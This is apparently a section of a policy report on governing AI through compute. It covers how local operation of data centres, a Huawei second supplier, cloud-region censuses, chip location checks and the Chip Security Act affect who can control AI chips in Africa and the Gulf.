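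Encryption keys do not hide who uses a service, when and how much, or stop a provider from closing an account it cannot read. They can also be hard to use legally. Egypt's 2003 telecoms law forbids users to encrypt communications with special equipment unless the regulator, the armed forces and the security agencies agree. A newspaper might have trouble getting that permission, though a ministry would get it easily.

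### What local operation prevents

When a local organization such as STC or a Kenyan state agency operates the service, it employs the staff and controls the passwords. A foreign government cannot give the staff orders through a parent company. The staff can also control remote maintenance. A foreign engineer asks for access, a local administrator opens a temporary connection to one machine, the system records the session, and the administrator closes the connection afterwards.

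Software updates are harder to control. Local staff decide when to install them but can seldom tell what is in them. Britain tried to solve this problem with a centre, open since 2010, where security-cleared engineers examined Huawei's code. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects and could give only limited assurance about the equipment. British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not blame the Chinese state. Such a centre would be just as useful for checking American software, but few African governments could afford one.

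Local staff can also keep a data centre running for a while after the supplier leaves. The servers will work without updates unless the software has to check its licence with the supplier. But security flaws accumulate, spare parts run out, and nobody adds new features. A government can keep the service running longer by stocking spare parts, having a third party hold a copy of the source code, and signing a contract that forbids remote shutdown.

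A government also needs another provider it can switch to. Moving ordinary websites and databases can take months. Moving an AI system from Ascend to Nvidia chips may also require rewriting software, so a government should test the move on a small system before it depends on a large one.

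## What a second supplier would do to the governance of compute

A government that can switch between American and Chinese suppliers is harder to cut off and harder to regulate from outside. If Huawei became a real second supplier, outsiders could still find large AI data centres and estimate their computing power. But no single government could deny a buyer chips, and many proposals for governing AI through compute depend on that ability.

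### Why compute is a convenient place to govern AI

Anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost, whereas an AI chip is a physical object that very few companies can make. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the first full statement of the case for regulating AI through its hardware. They name four properties of compute:

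- **Detectability.** Training a large model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide.
- **Excludability.** A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, or switch off a customer's access to it.
- **Quantifiability.** Regulators can measure computing power and set thresholds.
- **Concentrated supply.** Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, TSMC made most of the world's advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, built the machines TSMC needs for them.

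For example, a regulator could use these properties to require a safety test before any large training run, and have data centres turn away developers who had not passed. The 19 authors disagree about which such measures are desirable, and they advise against regulating small amounts of compute.

The argument is strongest for training. A finished model can run on a few chips, and people can share copies of it, so no regulator could find every copy. African customers would probably use AI chips mostly to run or fine-tune models, and compute rules would miss much of that work no matter who made the chips.

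### The four properties with two suppliers

A second supplier would weaken detection less than other tools for governing compute. Epoch AI estimated the size of Huawei's Horinger campus from its cooling equipment, a method that works for any maker's chips. Huawei's chips also use more electricity, which makes large sites easier to spot. Small sites are harder to spot, because a cluster like the one Huawei offered Egypt could fit in part of an ordinary data centre. Sastry and colleagues add that most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, so a satellite photograph may not show whether a building contains AI chips.

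With a second supplier, regulators could still count computing power, but less exactly. Total processing performance (TPP) can be calculated for Huawei's Ascend chips as well as for Nvidia's, so a regulator could add up the computing power of a data centre that uses both. But someone has to report the number of chips. American investigators can ask Nvidia for its sales records, as they did in the Megaspeed case. Huawei does not publish its output, and Chinese law could keep its records from foreign investigators.

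A second supplier would most weaken the power to withhold chips. When one country controls the supply, it can deny chips to a buyer by itself, but with two independent suppliers, both have to refuse. Suppose the United States sold chips to a Gulf data centre on condition that every large model trained there passed a safety test. The operator would accept as long as the tests were less of a burden than switching to Huawei's slower chips and different software, supplied without the condition. The US government can therefore ask for less as Nvidia's lead over Huawei shrinks.

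Some of this power would pass to China. Huawei could close a customer's account on its own cloud, and Beijing could use its Export Control Law to stop shipments.

Supply would still be concentrated in two countries, and although they are rivals, that is few enough for an agreement to work. If the American and Chinese governments attached the same safety conditions to their chips, buyers would have almost no other source. Nuclear exports offer a partial precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s, and China joined in 2004. But China has since built reactors in Pakistan that other members thought the group's guidelines ruled out, so agreeing on the same conditions would not guarantee that both governments applied them in the same way.

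### Where AI compute is and who controls it

Researchers at Oxford have produced the best-known maps of AI compute. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) examine how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. A country can have a lot of compute on its territory but depend on foreign companies for both the data centres and the chips.

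The Oxford researchers go through cloud providers' websites and customer menus, list every cloud region and note which AI chips a customer can rent there. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) applied this method to three American and three Chinese providers in October 2023. It found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions offered AI chips.

| Country | Cloud regions | Regions with AI chips | Newest chip offered |
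|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | Nvidia H100 (2022) |
| China | 36 | 27 | Nvidia A100 (2020) |
| Saudi Arabia | 2 | 1 | Nvidia V100 (2017) |
| South Africa | 3 | 1 | Nvidia V100 (2017) |
| UAE | 3 | 0 | None |
| Qatar | 2 | 0 | None |
| Bahrain | 1 | 0 | None |

The two Saudi regions were probably Huawei's and Alibaba's, since none of the three American companies had opened one there yet. If so, a Chinese cloud company was already renting out Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia in 2023. The chips were old enough to fall outside the American controls.

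Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North" and those with only older chips the "Compute South". Saudi Arabia and South Africa were in the South. The other Gulf states and the rest of Africa were in the "Compute Desert", where none of the six providers offered AI chips.

The census covered only five Nvidia models, so it would have missed a region full of Ascend chips. It also records which chips a region offers but not how many, so a region with ten V100s counts the same as one with ten thousand. The OECD has adopted the method and acknowledges this limit in *The geography of AI compute*.

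The 2025 study covered nine providers and found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries. South Africa was still the only African country on the list (ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*). American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6 (The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*). Only the United States and China had domestic chip suppliers (Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*).

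The Oxford team does not seem to have published a 2026 edition of its census, and the Gulf has changed a great deal since the last one. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts more government-backed infrastructure projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, with investment concentrated in the Middle East and East Asia. Humain, G42 and Cassava are not among the large cloud companies in the Oxford census, so even an updated version would understate how much computing power Saudi Arabia, the UAE and South Africa have unless it covered more providers.

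Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, approached the question through the companies that run data centres. They collected public reports on 775 planned and finished projects outside the United States up to the third quarter of 2024, and used announced investment as a rough measure of computing power.

| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
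|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | About 0% |

The operator was unknown for another 36% of the investment, and Chinese projects are probably under-reported. Chinese companies were the only operators from either power in eight countries, including Ghana, Zambia and Senegal. Senegal's place on that list may be misleading, since the best-known Chinese project there is a state data centre that Huawei built. Kenya and Saudi Arabia had operators from both powers.

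Richardson and colleagues combine their figures with an estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. With 48% of the remaining 46% added, the US government may have a legal claim over about 76% of the total. A legal claim is weaker than control, because the host country also has a claim. But every AI project whose chips were publicly known used American-designed chips. The US government could therefore reach nearly all of the known AI projects through the chips, and more than half by value through the operator as well, but it could not use either route to reach a Huawei data centre full of Ascend chips.

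### Reporting, cloud duties and registries

Most proposed tools would work in a data centre without American chips only if the host government or China took part.

| Tool | What it requires | Could it cover a data centre with no American chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large clusters | Owners tell a government where their clusters are and how big | Yes, if the host government requires it |
| Duties on cloud providers | Providers identify customers, keep records and refuse some requests | Yes, under the law of the host or of the provider's home country |
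| International chip registry | Makers and owners record who holds each chip | Only if Huawei or its customers reported to it |
| Chip location checks | A chip or an inspector confirms where the chip is | Only if Huawei built in the checks or the host allowed inspections |

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report clusters capable of 100 million trillion operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its threshold is still useful for comparing the sizes of chip deals. A cluster would need 100,000 Ascend 950DTs to reach it, and Huawei's offer to Egypt was 2% of that number. The 35,000 GB300s that the Commerce Department authorised for G42 would pass it if they all worked in one cluster. Rules for the largest training runs would thus apply to American-equipped sites in the Gulf long before they applied to a Huawei sale in Africa.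 As a second supplier, Huawei would begin to undermine such rules once it could export tens of thousands of chips, which it cannot do while Chinese customers are short of them.

Duties on cloud providers can work at a smaller scale. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how governments can lose control of their own AI systems, lists four roles for these companies: securing the machines, keeping records, verifying what developers tell regulators and enforcing rules. The American rule of November 2026 already makes data centres check large customers, but only if they use American chips. The US government could also regulate Amazon directly as an American company, even if Amazon filled a Riyadh data centre with non-American chips, but China has that power over Huawei Cloud.

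### How a chip could prove where it is

In a ping-based check, a trusted server near a chip's declared location sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures the total delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai that was declared to be in Riyadh would fail the check, because the round trip of more than 14,000 kilometres takes at least 70 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer but cannot speed it up, so a fast answer is good evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow answer may only mean that the network is busy.

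According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the American think tank IAPS, software alone could make such checks possible fairly cheaply. The more cautious *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicts that the checks would produce useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. However, it finds serious shortcomings and recommends that inspectors follow up on suspicious results.

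Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is. Tech Policy Press's *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks could help catch smugglers, but they would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting chips in Malaysia.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for American AI chips abroad. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025 (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill record on wtfvote.us. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, which could be pings or on-site audits. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman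 (2026), who has no legal training, sensibly objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise ones, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

The chip industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. In July the Senate was expected to add the bill to the annual defence policy act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). In mid-November negotiators were still working on the act and expected to release the final text in December.

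BIS might argue that the act also covers Ascend chips made with American tools, but that would have little practical effect because Huawei has no reason to build in a check for the US government. Tracking in American chips could even help Huawei's sales. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking functions in one of its chips, which Nvidia denied, and a foreign army might share the regulator's concern. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the act, instead expects that reliable checks would let BIS approve more exports, so fewer countries would turn to Chinese chips. Faster approval probably matters more than tracking to commercial buyers, but it may not to defence ministries.

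### What host governments could require

A host government's law applies to every data centre in the country, whoever made the chips. Norway already requires operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues note. Kenya or Egypt could ask operators for the number and type of their AI chips and the names of their largest customers, and make an operating licence or a grid connection depend on the answers. A country with enough chips for training could also require an audit before a large run.

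A second supplier could make such rules easier to enforce. If Egypt can replace Huawei with an American provider, or the other way round, it can credibly threaten to close a data centre that breaks the rules. Brookings (2026) recommends that governments diversify their suppliers and write portability into contracts so they can move their systems. Smaller countries might have more leverage if they work together. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries outside the United States and China pool some compute as a fallback, since a supplier can ignore rules made by a government that has no alternative.

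The main obstacle is that host governments have little motive to regulate compute strictly. They compete for data centres, and an operator that dislikes Kenya's rules can build in Rwanda. The government may also be the customer, as in Egypt's tender for military and surveillance systems, and would then be inspecting its own use of compute. Buying a "sovereign" system does not solve this problem. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that the companies selling such systems may end up defining what sovereignty means.

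### Agreements between governments

The trade truce between the United States and China affects compute by suspending the American affiliates rule, but it places no safety conditions on any chips.

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, coordinates the supply of chips and other materials for AI among American partners. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. China is not a member, so the group can align the policies of Nvidia's suppliers and customers but cannot stop Huawei from supplying buyers that those policies exclude.

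In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They can study and discuss compute but have no power to inspect a data centre or limit chip sales. African governments have mainly asked for more compute, and their joint declaration on AI includes "sovereign" infrastructure. These governments would have little reason to support a safety agreement that only kept chips away from them.

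An American-Chinese agreement on safety conditions would need a way to check that both sides complied, so detection and counting would keep their value. Satellite images and electricity use could help each side check the other's largest sites, including those the other side's companies run abroad. Small sites would need inspectors.

### A lever for rivalry or for safety

If the US government uses its control over chips mainly to beat China, other countries may stop trusting its requests for safety measures. A July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* opens with the statement that American technology "should serve as the foundation for the global ecosystem of artificial intelligence". A minister in Cairo who reads that could reasonably conclude that location checks on chips serve American commercial interests, and buy from Huawei to avoid them. US control over chips would then be weaker when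 a real danger arose. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks of governing compute.

There is some evidence that politics affects whose infrastructure countries accept. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, used their 2023 census to test what determines whether a country hosts American or Chinese clouds. Countries that imported more from one power hosted more of its data centres. They were much less likely to host data centres of a power they had a history of conflict with, even after the researchers accounted for the effect of conflict on trade. The study concludes that host governments make their own strategic choices rather than just giving in to pressure. However, a history of conflict is much more serious than a delayed export licence, so the result is weak evidence of how a country like Kenya would react to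 chip tracking.

Beijing would also want its own chips whatever the Americans did. So far, the US government has hardly used its control over chip exports to promote AI safety. The published conditions of its Gulf chip deals, for example, do not mention tests of what a model can do. A second supplier would therefore mostly take away an option that Washington has hardly used. Anyone who wants to attach safety conditions to chip exports has reason to do so before Huawei can export in volume. Foreign buyers would find such a condition more credible if American developers had to meet it too, and Beijing could then adopt the same condition without putting Chinese companies at a disadvantage.
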